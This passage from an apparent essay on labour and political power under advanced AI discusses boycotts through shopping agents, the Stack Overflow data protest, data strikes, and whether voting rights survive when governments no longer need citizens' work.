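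AI could make a boycott easier to join. Someone who shops through an agent such as Muse could tell it to avoid a company's products, including brands whose owner is not obvious. Shoppers would still be tempted to buy the cheapest product while others pay more to keep the boycott going. The company that runs the agent could also refuse to support a boycott. And because people can withhold only the money they have, companies would lose less from a boycott if AI greatly reduced what most people earn.

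Data has been harder to withhold. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. Some users deleted or defaced their best answers in protest, but they had already given the site a permanent licence by agreeing to its terms. The site restored the answers, suspended some of the protesters, and went ahead with the deal.

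A larger strike might have done better. In simulations published in 2019, Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen found that users could noticeably damage a recommendation system if enough of them withheld their data. But a company can keep training on old data. And because one person's new data rarely matters, data strikes have the same free-rider problem as dues. A union might have more success withholding records that only its members can produce. For example, if an employer needed recordings of skilled technicians to train their replacement, the technicians could refuse to make them, though this would work only until the employer had enough recordings.

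### Whether votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs

Retired people are the best evidence that votes and law can be enough. They cannot strike, yet most democracies protect their pensions, partly because older people vote in large numbers. In the United States, AARP has organized tens of millions of older people. The data-centre measures fit this view too, since people did not have to be useful to an AI company to vote against its construction plans. If this view is right, an association should focus its members' effort on turnout and legislation, and losing the ability to strike would be a serious but survivable setback.

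The opposing argument is that people won votes and legal rights because the powerful needed or feared them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to head off revolution. Governments also needed mass armies, and employers could not run factories without workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to a state that AI could staff. On this view, pensions are weak evidence, because the people who pay for them are still working, have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves.

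Oil states offer a partial test, because a government with oil income needs less tax from its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a government needs less tax. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so its history cannot show what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens' work.
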